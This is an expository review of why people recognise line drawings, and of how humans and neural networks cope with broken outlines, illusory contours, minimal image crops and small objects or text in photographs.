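Cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, which are places where brightness changes abruptly. Bilge Sayim and Patrick Cavanagh proposed in 2011 that people recognise line drawings because artists put lines where a real scene would have edges, so the lines activate the same cells. If they are right, a drawing keeps most of what the early visual system picks out and omits the rest of the scene.

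Hertzmann (2021), in *The Role of Edges in Line Drawing Perception*, raises four objections to this account. The most serious, which Sayim and Cavanagh had raised themselves, is that the edges in a photograph are not the same as the lines in a drawing. Shadows and textures produce many edges that artists leave out, and artists draw lines where photographs have no edge. The account therefore needs a further process to determine which edges count.

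Second, people see more than edges. The cortex also has cells that respond to thin lines and to overall brightness, and people can easily tell a black line from the border of a dark shape. Hertzmann also asks why it would be useful for a visual system to ignore all the evidence that it is looking at flat paper and respond only to the edges, which the account does not explain.

His last objection is that people also understand mosaics, stippling and Impressionist paintings, whose edges don't match those of real scenes. He concedes that this doesn't disprove an account meant only for line drawings, but he would prefer one explanation for all these kinds of picture.

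The edge account is better at explaining where people draw lines. In a 2008 study, Forrester Cole and colleagues asked artists to draw three-dimensional models and checked which computer methods best predicted their lines. Methods based on edges and brightness gradients had a small but consistent advantage.

Hertzmann replies that where people draw lines and why lines work are separate questions. An artist might add a line along the nose, where realistic shading would have no dark line, because the nose would look flat without it. The line exaggerates the curve but gives the viewer a more accurate idea of the shape.

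### Drawings as realistic images

Hertzmann's own account, the realism hypothesis, is that people interpret a basic line drawing as they would a realistic image of the same object under particular conditions. The object is matt white and the only light is a headlight at the viewer's position. The brightness of a point $\mathbf{p}$ on the surface is then

$$I = \frac{\mathbf{n}\cdot(\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{p})}{\|\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{p}\|},$$

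where $\mathbf{c}$ is the position of the viewer and $\mathbf{n}$ is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the surface. A surface that faces the viewer has a brightness of 1. Where it curves out of sight, $\mathbf{n}$ is at right angles to the line of sight and the brightness falls to 0.

A distant ball is the simplest example. Its brightness at a fraction $\rho$ of the way from the centre of its image to the rim is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is still 0.87 halfway out and 0.44 nine tenths of the way out. The share of the image darker than some value $t$ is $t^2$, so only 1% is darker than 0.1. This 1% is a thin ring at the rim, so someone copying the image with only a black pen would draw a circle.

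More complicated objects also have dark creases inside the outline, where the brightness reaches a local minimum without falling to 0. Computer graphics researchers call the lines traced along these creases suggestive contours. Together with outlines and related curves, they predict most of the lines artists draw.

A line drawing can be farther in L2 distance from the image it resembles than from a blank page. For a ball 100 pixels wide on a white page, drawn with an outline two pixels thick, the distance between the drawing and the headlight image is about 30, while erasing the drawing takes a change of about 25. Making the ball glossy would lighten its interior and bring the headlight image closer to the drawing. Even so, the hypothesis works only if vision gives far more weight to the pattern of dark lines than to the grey shading between them.

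White-on-black drawings illustrate the same point. Inverting a solid black drawing on white paper changes every pixel by 1, the largest possible change by any norm, but people can still recognise the cat. Hertzmann compares white-on-black drawings to photographs lit from the sides, in which the rims of objects glow. He thinks white-on-black and black-on-white drawings give different impressions of the lighting, which is hard to explain if people respond only to the positions of edges. This is his own observation, not an experimental result.

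The hypothesis has more difficulty with cubes. Under a headlight, a cube's faces have different shades of grey, with no dark lines between them. Hertzmann suggests that people may take the drawn lines for rounded corners, painted markings or thin grooves, or may simply have learned what they mean. Having so many possible explanations makes the hypothesis difficult to refute with a drawing of a cube. It also does not easily explain Cole and colleagues' finding that the drawings conveyed shape best for the cube with a hole, which is mostly flat faces and sharp ridges, and worst for smooth shapes like the vertebra. The edge account explains ridges more easily, since the brightness changes abruptly from one face to the next.

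The two accounts can be combined. Hertzmann describes a modified edge account in which lines activate the cells that a headlight image would, rather than those that an ordinary photograph would. This removes the problem of shadows and textures and is compatible with his own hypothesis. The remaining dispute is whether only edges matter or whether overall brightness and gradients do too.

Brain recordings have not settled whether an edge-based account or realism better explains why people recognise line drawings. Singer and colleagues consider their results consistent with an edge-based account, while Hertzmann cites earlier evidence of the same kind in support of realism. Singer and colleagues used colour photographs. A better test, which Hertzmann proposes in *Why Does Line Drawing Work?*, would compare responses to drawings with responses to matching headlight images.

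### Networks trained on photographs

If understanding drawings follows from understanding real images, as Hertzmann hypothesises, any system that understands real images, including a machine, should also understand drawings. He tried this informally with a neural network that had learned only from photographs and video to estimate how far away each part of a scene is. It gave plausible results for some drawings, especially of streets, and poor ones for many others. Some success is surprising given how different drawings are from the training images, but he didn't report a success rate.

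Image classifiers have done worse than people at recognising line drawings. Biscione and colleagues describe a toolbox, *MindSet: Vision*, that contains test images for 30 findings from psychology. One set has line drawings of 36 kinds of object that standard classifiers are trained to recognise in photographs. Other sets replace the lines with dots, fill in the shape as a silhouette, or show it only through a texture of repeated characters.

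Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks, most of them among the top scorers on Brain-Score, a ranking of how closely models resemble biological vision. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a network's five best guesses. People score over 90% on these kinds of images. The networks did best on plain drawings and silhouettes but still fell far short of people, and the gap widened for the dotted and textured versions.

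Earlier research had found that networks do somewhat better on silhouettes than on line drawings. A silhouette also changes much more of the page. For the ball 100 pixels wide, the silhouette covers about 7,850 pixels and the outline about 620.

The usual explanation for such failures comes from a 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. They made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly named the texture, while people named the shape. A network that depends on texture would find little information it can use in a line drawing. This explanation would also reconcile the failures with Hertzmann's hypothesis, since such a network doesn't understand photographs the way people do.

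Biscione and colleagues note that newer networks, trained on much larger datasets, have begun to favour shape over texture, as people do. But a network can favour shape without using it the way people do. In 2022 Nicholas Baker and James Elder cut silhouettes in two and mirrored the top half, which changes the overall shape but keeps most local details intact. People became much worse at recognising the objects, while networks, including some trained to favour shape, did about as well as before.

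Large datasets also complicate the comparison with people. Some of the networks in the toolbox study learned from huge collections of web images, which may well include line drawings. Success after such training would show that a network can learn to recognise drawings, but would give little evidence of whether it can do so from photographs alone.

### Vision-language models and sketches

The same doubt applies to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Biscione and colleagues tested GPT-4 soon after its release and found it was good at naming line drawings and silhouettes, but it mistook a textured banana for a crescent moon or a pair of scissors. In 2025 Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs tested several newer models on images from the toolbox. The newer models did much better on dotted, textured and silhouette images, but still failed to match people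 on many simpler visual tasks. Biscione and colleagues leave open whether the improvement reflects more human-like vision or more training on similar pictures.

Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025) report in *O3SLM* that large vision-language models struggle with hand-drawn sketches. They attribute this to the lack of a large dataset that links sketches with photographs and written instructions, and they built one to train their own model.

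Recognising a figure from scattered cues is a related skill. *GestaltBench* (2026) tested three models and two people on the same 60 questions about images in which local cues combine into a larger figure. GPT-5.5 answered 18% correctly, GLM-5V-Turbo 28% and Qwen3.7-Plus 30%. The two people averaged 67%, though they are a small sample. Results varied with the type of image, and on one type the best model scored 88%, compared with 71% for people.

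A model can also know a lot about drawings that it didn't learn from the one it is shown. Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues (2026), in *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs*, gave nine models a sketch, the name of the object and a shuffled list of its parts, and asked in what order someone had drawn them. The models' answers followed human habits, most closely for objects that people nearly always draw in the same order. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1 for ordering pairs of parts correctly. Control tests with blank, missing or mismatched sketches indicated that this knowledge came from the language side of the models.

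Finding the parts does require the image. Utintu and colleagues used a model's internal attention, the weight it gives to each region of an image, to check whether that attention fell on the part named in a question. The method worked on both sketches and photographs without extra training. But in a pilot test that turned photographs into progressively sparser drawings, the attention fell on the wrong place more and more often, though it remained almost as tightly focused.

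## Broken outlines and illusory contours

People can still easily name a drawing that has lost much of its ink, but some gaps make this far harder than others of the same length. Much of the difference depends on how people join the remaining lines. They automatically connect line ends that point towards each other, which fills many gaps but can also link lines from different parts of an object.

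### Gaps that people can and cannot fill

Biederman describes a 1985 experiment in which he and Blickle erased parts of drawings of 35 common objects in two ways, removing about the same length of line each time. In the *recoverable* version, the gaps were mostly in the middle of lines, where continuing the line straight or along its curve restores the missing piece. In the *non-recoverable* version, the gaps were where parts of the object meet, and the remaining line ends pointed at each other across the join. On a cup, for example, the curve of the handle ran smoothly into the curve of the back rim, so the handle no longer looked like a separate part. Some gaps also turned a junction of three lines into a plain corner, which makes a solid part look flat.

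Both versions are the same drawing with the same amount of black ink removed, so the two changes are about equally large under every norm. The versions were very different for the people who had to name them. Participants got 65% of the recoverable drawings wrong when they saw them for 100 milliseconds, but named them accurately at longer exposures. They named undamaged drawings almost perfectly when shown them for 100 milliseconds, so they presumably needed the extra time to fill the gaps. Biederman estimates that this takes about 200 milliseconds.

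The median error rate for the non-recoverable drawings was 100%. People rarely guessed a wrong object and mostly said they didn't know. Error rates were still above 75% when people had five seconds to look. The main exceptions were drawings in which a part had survived by accident, such as the rings of a pair of scissors, and people could name those within 200 milliseconds. Even participants who had seen and named every intact drawing before the experiment got more than 60% of the non-recoverable versions wrong with five seconds to look.

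The non-recoverable drawings had missing corners as well as false connections, and either could have made them unreadable. To find out which, Biederman and Blickle erased 25%, 45% or 65% of the lines in drawings of 18 objects, either around the corners or in the middle of lines, without creating false connections. In the hardest condition, with 65% of the lines gone and 100 milliseconds to look, people got 54% wrong when the corners were missing and 31% wrong when the middles were. At 750 milliseconds the error rate was below 10% in both cases.

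A missing corner therefore slows recognition, but people can fill it in within a second, whereas a false connection misleads them however long they look. The two experiments used different sets of drawings, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference between error rates below 10% and above 75% is large.

Recognition also depends on whether the gaps are spread over the whole object. In another experiment, some drawings lacked whole parts, while others had lost the same length of line in small gaps across every part. People did better with the drawings that lacked whole parts when these were shown for 65 milliseconds, but at 200 milliseconds they were faster with the ones that had small gaps. Biederman proposes that people can use an intact part immediately but must first repair a broken one, and that once they have repaired all the parts, they can use the complete object to identify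 it.

### Missing lines in drawn scenes

A drawing of a beach or a street has no single outline to break. In *Simple line drawings suffice for functional MRI decoding of natural scene categories*, Walther, Chai and colleagues (2011) tested which lines matter in such drawings. Artists had traced photographs of beaches, city streets, forests, highways, mountains and offices, and a computer had recorded every stroke. Walther and colleagues removed 50% or 75% of the line pixels by deleting strokes, starting with either the longest or the shortest.

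Walther and colleagues showed thirteen people sets of three drawings in quick succession. The first and last drawings were intact and belonged to the same category, and participants had to say whether the damaged drawing between them did too. The researchers adjusted the exposure time until each person scored about 70% with intact drawings, where guessing would give 50%. The average exposure was 175 milliseconds per drawing.

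People did better than chance even with 75% of the line pixels missing. With half the pixels missing, it didn't matter whether the long or the short strokes were removed, but at 75%, people did worse without the long strokes. Long strokes tend to separate large areas, such as sky and sea, while short ones mark details like leaves and windows.

The loss of corners and crossings can't explain this result, because deleting the long strokes removed fewer of them (70%) than deleting the short ones (81%). However, the score for intact drawings was only 20 percentage points above guessing, which left little room for differences to show. Telling a beach from an office also requires less detail than naming an object.

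The arrangement of the lines matters too. *Disentangling the Roles of Junctions and Spatial Relations Between Contours* cites a 2014 experiment in which Walther and Shen randomly shifted the lines in drawings of scenes. Every line was still there, but people mixed up different pairs of categories than they did with the intact drawings. This suggests that people use the relations between lines, such as where the lines meet, to categorize scenes.

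### How people join fragments

People see a dog behind a fence post as one animal, although the post splits its outline in two. Shipley and Kellman (1992), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects and Illusory Figures*, tested a rule for which edges people join across a gap. To apply it, draw a line at right angles to each edge where the edge stops, and extend the two lines until they cross. If the shorter line has length $r$, the longer one has length $R$ and the angle between them is $\varphi$, people can join the edges when

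$$0 \le R\cos\varphi \le r.$$

The left-hand condition means the joining curve turns by at most 90 degrees. The right-hand condition means the two edges would meet in the gap if both continued straight. Edges on the same circle always satisfy the right-hand condition, because $R$ and $r$ are equal. For edges on the same straight line, the perpendiculars never cross and the joining curve doesn't turn. Shipley and Kellman treat this as the easiest case.

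The rule applies to the edges of solid areas. Shipley and Kellman say that thin outlines work differently, so the rule explains Biederman's line drawings only loosely.

### The Kanizsa triangle

The same process can make people see a shape that nobody drew. The best-known example is the Kanizsa triangle, named after the psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa. It consists of three black discs on white paper, each with a wedge cut out. The notches face the centre and mark the corners of a triangle. People see a white triangle with sharp edges lying on top of three whole discs, although the paper between the discs is blank.

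Shipley and Kellman asked students to rate the clarity of the edges in similar illusory squares from 0 to 10. The average rating was 8.9 when the notch edges lined up across the gap. It fell to 3.0 when one pair of discs was 0.33 degrees of visual angle out of line, and to 3.8 when the edges on one side were tilted by about 26 degrees. Combining the tilt and the shift raised the rating to 4.7, as the rule predicts, because the shift moves the point where the extended edges meet back into the gap. In a separate experiment with parallel edges, the illusion was weak or absent beyond a misalignment of about 0.25 degrees, which is 6.5 millimetres on a screen 1.5 metres away.

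Students also rated how strongly the visible pieces of partly hidden squares seemed to belong together. When the hidden and illusory squares had the same visible edges, the average ratings for the two kinds of square were almost perfectly correlated (0.98 in one experiment and 0.96 in another). Shipley and Kellman conclude that one process completes both kinds of figure.

The rule has exceptions. UNSW's demonstration *Subjective Contours May be Seen Without Relatability*, based on work by the psychologist Barbara Gillam, shows illusory contours in thin-line figures that lack the alignment the rule requires. In Shipley and Kellman's own data, some figures that broke the rule got higher ratings than some that followed it, though figures that broke it averaged 2.4 and those that followed it averaged 5.4.

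In *Global and local perceptual style, field-independence, and central coherence*, turning the notched discs in place by 5, 10 or 15 degrees made an illusory rectangle look fat or thin. Small turns like these bend the shape without removing it. A half turn removes it by pointing every notch away from the centre, as in the control figures of *Induction of Kanizsa Contours Requires Awareness of the Inducing Context*. Turning all the notches to face the same way also removes the shape.

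Closing the notches should also remove the shape. Shipley and Kellman explain that people start to extend an edge only at a sharp corner, and a complete circle has no corners.

Ringach and Shapley (1996), in *Spatial and Temporal Properties of Illusory Contours and Amodal Boundary Completion*, studied how people complete edges by having them tell fat shapes from thin ones. Lines drawn between the discs made people worse at this, so adding ink in the right place can disrupt a contour, as erasing ink can. People could bridge gaps as wide as 13 degrees of visual angle. Completion had a first phase of about 117 milliseconds and a second of 140 to 200 milliseconds. Those times fit Biederman's finding that 100 milliseconds is too short to repair a broken drawing.

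People can judge the whole shape without seeing the notches clearly. In *Illusory Contours over Pathological Retinal Scotomas* (2011), De Stefani, Pinello and colleagues tested three young people who had lost central vision, placing the discs around the blind area so that the illusory sides ran through it. All three could tell fat rectangles from thin ones about as well as people with healthy eyes. But when all the discs faced the same way, two of them did no better than chance at judging the angle of the notches. The researchers infer that coarse information from the discs is enough to produce the shape.

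Expectations also affect the illusion. Davidson Litvak, Tal and Mudrik (2025) ran five experiments with 1,148 people in total for *Semantic priming modulates the strength and direction of the Kanizsa illusion*. The notched discs look like the video game character Pac-Man, and reminding people of the game beforehand changed how they saw the illusion.

### The size of the change

The norms of such changes can be calculated if the figure's dimensions are known. *The effects of Kanizsa contours on temporal integration and attention* used an illusory square made from four discs, each with a radius of 11 pixels, with 6-pixel gaps between neighbouring discs. Each side of the square is therefore 28 pixels long. The notches in the discs form 22 pixels of each side, and viewers see an illusory edge across the other 6.

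A full disc covers $\pi \times 11^2 \approx 380$ pixels, and each notch removes a quarter of it, or 95 pixels. Turning a disc by $\theta$ degrees, up to 90, changes $2 \times 380 \times \theta/360$ pixels because it fills one wedge and opens another. The table assumes solid black discs on the white 224 by 224 square from the first section.

| Change to all four discs | L0 and L1 | L2 | What people see |
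|---|---|---|---|
| Turn by 10 degrees | 84 | 9.2 | A fatter or thinner shape |
| Fill the notches | 380 | 19.5 | Four discs |
| Turn by 180 degrees | 760 | 27.6 | Four notched discs |
| Erase the discs | 1,140 | 33.8 | A blank page |

Filling the notches changes less than 1% of the image and removes a square with an area of 784 pixels. The change is smaller for a triangle because its angles add up to 180 degrees, so the three wedges together make half a disc, or 190 pixels at this size. Measured by L-infinity, every change in the table is as large as possible, since some pixels switch between black and white.

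### Networks and broken polygons

*Degraded Polygons Raise Fundamental Questions of Neural Network Perception* (Tang and Ley, 2023) adapted Biederman's test for machines. They drew regular polygons, from triangles to octagons, with black outlines two pixels thick. They erased 10% to 70% of each outline, either around the corners or in the middle of the sides. For a hexagon with a radius of 50 pixels, erasing 30% removes about 180 pixels.

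Four networks learned from ImageNet photographs and then from whole polygons. All four named more than 99.7% of new whole polygons correctly. On broken polygons, three of the networks did worse when the middles of the sides were missing than when the corners were. The fourth, a vision transformer, did about equally badly in both cases.

With 30% of the outline missing, one network, ResNet-18, averaged 91% accuracy over the six shapes without corners and 60% without the middles of sides. Without the middles, it still recognised every triangle and octagon, but only 0.2% of hexagons and 0.9% of heptagons. With half the outline missing, it averaged 43% without corners and 39% without the middles. A version first trained on computer-generated fractals instead of photographs relied on sides even more, averaging 72% without corners and 36% without the middles.

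Tang and Ley call this the opposite of human behaviour, but their human figures come from Biederman's drawings of everyday objects, which people saw for 100 milliseconds. Nobody tested people on the polygons. People would probably cope well with a gap in the middle of a straight side, since that is the easiest kind to bridge. They might also do well without the corners, since they could count the remaining sides. The experiment shows that networks can fail on gaps that look trivial, but it doesn't show that people and networks depend on opposite parts of a polygon.

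### Fragmented objects in people and networks

Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, showed people and machines the same pictures of 48 objects, such as boots, lamps and bananas, with the outlines replaced by separate fragments. The fullest version had as many fragments as would fit along the outline without overlapping, and the sparsest had 12% of that number. Half of the 50 participants saw short line segments that followed the outline, and the other half saw round dots. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and participants then chose one of 12 categories, so guessing would be correct 8.3% of the time.

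Lonnqvist and colleagues tested 1,038 networks. They tested some directly, using the labels those networks had already learned. For a second test, they trained a simple classifier on each network's internal responses to 120 other fragmented pictures. The accuracies below come from curves they fitted to the results for people and for 528 ready-made networks.

| Fragments shown | People | Networks, direct answers | Networks, extra training |
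|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

With extra training, the networks matched people on the sparsest pictures but improved much less than people did as fragments were added. Most did well on complete outlines, so their difficulty began when the outlines were broken into fragments. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, was an exception and came close to human accuracy without extra training.

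People always saw the sparsest pictures first, which could have given them practice. Ten new participants who saw only the fullest fragmented version did just as well, so practice doesn't seem to explain the human advantage.

Among the networks, the number of training images predicted accuracy best, with a correlation of 0.81, and network design mattered much less. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that a network can learn to join contours from enough data, without special wiring.

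Their evidence for joining is that people did better with line segments than with dots. Networks did too, by a smaller margin on average, and the margin tended to be larger in networks trained on more images. But a segment also shows the direction of the outline at that point, which a dot can't, so some of the advantage could come from this extra information even if a network never joins the fragments.

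A training experiment gives more direct evidence that networks can learn about shape from fragments. Lonnqvist and colleagues trained small networks on ordinary photographs together with fragmented versions of them. These networks favoured shape over texture more strongly than a network other researchers had trained for that purpose, though they became slightly worse at recognising colour photographs. Adding complete outlines to the training had little or no such effect.

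### Scattered and targeted loss

People can recognize a drawing with much of its outline missing if the gaps are scattered. When shown only 35% of the fragments, they still chose the right category about half the time from a brief glimpse, and Biederman's participants needed only 750 milliseconds to name most drawings with 65% of the lines missing. Removing 65% of the 2,000-pixel cat would change 1,300 pixels, with an L2 norm of 36.

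A smaller loss can do more damage if it makes the remaining lines join up wrongly. Biederman illustrates this with two versions of one drawing. The version with considerably less line left is recognisable with some effort, but the fuller one is not, because its gaps create false connections. He didn't search for the smallest deletion that would make a drawing unreadable, so the smallest erasure that would do this to the cat is still unknown.

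## Smallest recognisable crops and small objects

In *Atoms of Recognition in Human and Computer Vision* (2016), Shimon Ullman and colleagues searched for the point at which recognition fails by cutting photographs down step by step until most people could no longer name the object.

### The search for minimal images

The Weizmann Institute's *Minimal Recognizable Configurations (MIRCs) Project* page describes how researchers started with ten greyscale photographs of different objects, including a ship, a horse and an eagle. Whenever at least half of the viewers could name the object in a picture, the researchers made five reduced versions of it. Four were slightly smaller crops, each keeping a different corner, and the fifth showed the same view at a lower resolution. New viewers then tried to name the object in each version. A picture is a minimal image if at least half of its viewers can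 name the object, but fewer than half can name it in any one of the five reduced versions.

Someone who has just seen a horse will also see it in a smaller crop, so each person viewed only one version of each photograph. The experiment therefore needed about 14,000 people, recruited online, who together viewed 3,553 different crops with no time limit.

The researchers measured crops in image samples, the points needed to record a picture without losing detail. The number of samples is twice the picture's highest spatial frequency, and enlarging the picture on a screen doesn't change it. The starting photographs were 50 samples wide. *Full interpretation of minimal images* (Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman, 2017) gives an average width of about 15 samples for minimal images, so a typical one contained about 225 brightness values. Some showed a small part of the object in detail, and others showed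 nearly all of it coarsely.

Recognition fell suddenly at this point, by an average of 57 percentage points between a minimal image and the least recognisable of its five reduced versions. Because only about 30 people saw each crop, picking the largest of five differences inflates the figure a little, but not enough to explain a drop of that size. In a lecture at MIT, Ullman argued that the sudden drop also shows that people rely on similar features. If they relied on different ones, they would fail at different stages and the average would decline gradually.

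The change that causes the drop is small compared with the whole photograph but not with the crop. Ben-Yosef and colleagues give each reduction as 20%, while the example in Ullman's lecture goes from 50 samples to 48. Cutting 20% from the width and height of a crop 15 samples wide removes 36% of its area, and cutting two samples from each removes 25%. Pixel norms don't measure this change well, because the researchers displayed every crop at 100 by 100 pixels, so cropping also shifted and enlarged what remained.

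### The bow of a ship

In one of the published pairs, which shows part of a ship, about 79% of viewers recognised the larger crop and none recognised the smaller one. The crops share many contours, but the smaller one lacks the tip of the bow, where two edges meet at a sharp angle.

The cut also removed everything else along the edge of the crop, so the pair alone can't prove that the tip was responsible. Ben-Yosef and colleagues acknowledge that a pair may differ in several ways, and they looked for other pairs that differed in the same feature. In another pair, losing a sharp meeting of contours lowered recognition from 90% to 27%. They also checked whether adding the feature to a computer model helped it find the parts of an object.

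In another pair, recognition of a man in a suit fell from 64% to 3% when the crop lost the left edge of his tie. In other pairs, a crop of a horse's head lost the join between two contours of the muzzle, and another crop of a ship lost the texture of the water.

In Biederman's experiments, people recognised most drawings within a second even when the corners were missing. Unlike the small crops, his drawings showed whole objects, so viewers could use the remaining parts. Whole photographs also contain many recognisable parts. Ullman and colleagues found about 17 overlapping minimal images per photograph on average, so painting over the tip of the bow in the full picture would leave many other recognisable regions untouched.

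People identified about eight parts within a typical minimal image. In one of the ship, they consistently pointed out the bow, the mast, the upper edge of the deck and the line where the hull meets the water. People who recognised the object could also identify its parts, but when a crop became too small, they could do neither. Cropping off one corner can therefore stop people from recognising what the remaining lines depict.

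Recognising a minimal image also takes time. Ullman's *Minimal Images Class* reports results from 277 people, who recognised 20% of such crops when each appeared for 200 milliseconds and was followed by a masking pattern, 51% after one second with a mask, and 68% with no time limit. By comparison, people can name a complete line drawing after 100 milliseconds. The Weizmann researchers suggest that the brain first makes a rough guess at the object and then checks whether the expected parts are in place. The improvement with longer viewing fits this idea but doesn't establish it, since people might just need more time to take in a blurry picture.

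### Who chose the crops

Ullman and colleagues tested five kinds of computer model, including a deep neural network and HMAX, a model of the primate visual system. They trained the models on whole objects. Each model scored every crop by how likely it was to show the object, and the researchers set the passing score so that the model accepted as many minimal images as people recognised. They then counted how many of the reduced versions also passed.

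*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* gives the average gap between the two kinds of crop as 71 percentage points for people and 14 for the models. The models were also bad at recognising minimal images, because they gave high scores to many pictures that didn't contain the object. In an example from Ullman's lecture, a deep network's accuracy was 3% or 4%, and training on minimal images instead of whole objects raised it to about 60%.

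The models' low accuracy is better evidence that they differ from people than the lack of a large recognition gap is. The researchers chose pairs of crops in which people recognised one and not the other, which guaranteed a large gap for people. A model that relied on other features could have equally sudden drops in recognition on other crops, and this selection would mostly miss them.

Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, found many such drops. They gave three networks every possible square crop of a given size from 500 ImageNet photographs. A crop counted as fragile if moving it by one pixel, or making it two pixels narrower and shorter, changed whether the network's answer was right. An answer was right if the correct label was among the network's top five guesses.

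ResNet was the most fragile of the three networks. Among crops a fifth as wide as the photograph's shorter side, shrinking the crop could change the result for almost 8%. Among crops four fifths as wide as that side, the figure was still almost 2%. For an image to be minimal for humans, recognition must fail under all five reductions, so the closest equivalent for a network is a crop whose result changes under every possible two-pixel reduction. About one in 250 of the smaller crops met this condition.

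Srivastava and colleagues then showed 40 fragile crops and their altered versions to separate groups of 20 people. People's recognition differed by 14.5 percentage points on average, while the networks' confidence differed by 56 points. This nearly reverses the earlier result. In both cases, the gap was larger for the group, people or networks, for which the crops were fragile.

The selection of crops can't explain all the differences, however. Srivastava and colleagues searched six of Ullman's original photographs for the networks' own minimal crops and compared them with the human ones at the same sizes. Networks had an average of 13.4 minimal crops per photograph and people had 5.3, and the two sets overlapped by less than 6%. The human crops centred on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head and wing, while the networks' crops contained mostly background. The changes that affected the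 networks were also much smaller. Taking two pixels off each dimension of a crop 300 pixels wide removes 1.3% of its area, while taking 20% off each dimension removes 36%.

One possible cause is that networks are sensitive to small shifts in an object's position. Srivastava and colleagues tested this with a network designed to be largely insensitive to such shifts. When they moved a tiny picture by one pixel on a black background, the network's label changed 10% of the time, compared with 75% for an earlier version. But shifting the edges of a 12-pixel crop still changed the label in about 65% of cases. Shifting a crop adds one row of pixels and removes another, whereas moving a complete picture keeps all its pixels. Training on small crops made the problem less common but didn't eliminate it.

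Those networks date from 2014 to 2016. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* later searched for the smallest recognisable patches in networks trained on sketches. Accuracy barely improved when each detector in a network received input from an area larger than 47 by 47 pixels, which is about 4% of a 224 by 224 image. The study concludes that the networks recognise even sketches mainly from local features, though they can combine small features into larger ones.

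### When the whole object is small

When a question about a photograph depends on something small, a few pixels can decide the answer. In Ullman's example, photographs of people drinking from bottles show very different people, poses and settings, but the spot where the bottle meets the mouth looks almost the same in all of them. Replacing the bottle with a microphone would make the person appear to be singing, even though nearly all of the picture would be unchanged.

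Removing a small object is different from removing part of a larger one. When the ship in the crop loses its tip, the ship is still there but people can't recognise it. If someone removes a distant boat from a photograph and fills the gap with sea, the picture no longer contains a boat, so a viewer who stops reporting one is right.

Such a change can be very small relative to the image. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels takes up less than 0.001% of a drone photograph of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels. If the patch is a black car on white ground, erasing it changes the photograph by an L2 norm of 20, the same as erasing the small black object on the white square in the first section. That norm is about 9% of the largest possible change to the square, but only 0.3% of the largest possible change to the photograph.

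The surroundings can help a viewer guess what a small object is. A hand raised to the mouth suggests a bottle even when the bottle is a blur, but the guess will be wrong if the hand holds a microphone. Srivastava and colleagues note that networks can often name an object from a crop that contains only background, because they have learned which settings go with which objects. A correct answer about a small object therefore doesn't prove that a model detected it. Surroundings can also make small objects harder to detect, and *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) cites several studies in which vision-language models missed small targets in cluttered pictures.

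### Reading small text in photographs

Text is useful for testing whether a model can see small details because it is hard to guess from the surroundings. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) used 4,370 questions whose answers were written in a photograph, such as on a sign. They called the text small if it filled less than 0.5% of the picture, medium up to 5%, and large above that. They also tried showing the model an enlarged crop of the text alongside the full photograph. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

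| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Small, with crop | Medium, with crop | Large, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12 | 20 | 36 | 56 | 52 | 46 |
| InstructBLIP | 22 | 31 | 45 | 70 | 62 | 53 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39 | 48 | 51 | 70 | 65 | 57 |
| Qwen-VL | 56 | 65 | 69 | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 73 | 69 | 76 | 81 | 72 |

With the crop, all five models did better on small text than they had on large text without the crop, so the questions about small text were not harder in themselves. The older models received very little information about small text. LLaVA-1.5 divides each picture into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, so text that fills 0.5% of the picture has the area of about three patches.

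Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a model's internal attention fell on the text and found it concentrated there whether or not the answer was right, so misplaced attention did not usually explain the failures. BLIP-2, for instance, read "moma" as "ama" and called an egret "white" when asked what type of bird it was, then gave the right answers as the picture zoomed in.

A cropping method can therefore use a model's own attention to choose where to crop. On V\*, a set of questions about small details in large photographs, the method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 42% to 62% without further training. It helped less with counting and with relations between objects because it enlarges only one region. *ActiveScope* (2026) describes newer methods that find an important region and zoom in on it, and proposes one that looks for several regions at once.

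Zhang and colleagues conclude that size causes the errors, but cropping both enlarges the text and removes its surroundings. *CIVET* (2025) varied the size of objects directly and found that shrinking them to a quarter of their size lowered accuracy in most cases for every model tested. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* separates the two effects of zooming and reports that some models benefit more from enlarging the object and others from removing the background.

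### Details lost before a model sees them

Zooming could not have helped the people in Ullman's experiment, because they already saw every crop enlarged, and enlargement can't restore what a crop has cut off. Zooming helps vision-language models partly because many online services shrink large photographs before the model sees them, while the original file still contains the detail. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, calculate that a car 20 pixels wide in an 8,000 by 6,000 photograph is only about 6 pixels wide when it reaches Claude.

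Vohra and Xu measured the effect with printed five-character codes on grey backgrounds of different sizes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read half of the codes when the capitals were 4.2 pixels high on a background 1,024 pixels wide, but needed 12.0 pixels on one 8,000 pixels wide. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 4.2 and 13.2 pixels. To check that shrinking was responsible, they also tested Claude models with a setting that kept fewer pixels. On the largest background, the usual setting preserves 1.74 times as much detail in each direction as the lower one. With the lower setting, the smallest readable text was 1.73 times as tall for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 times as tall for Sonnet.

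They then asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in real photographs. They sent each photograph whole, or with up to nine enlarged tiles cut from it, or in two steps, in which the model selected a region and then received an enlarged view of it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Whole photograph | With tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
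| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
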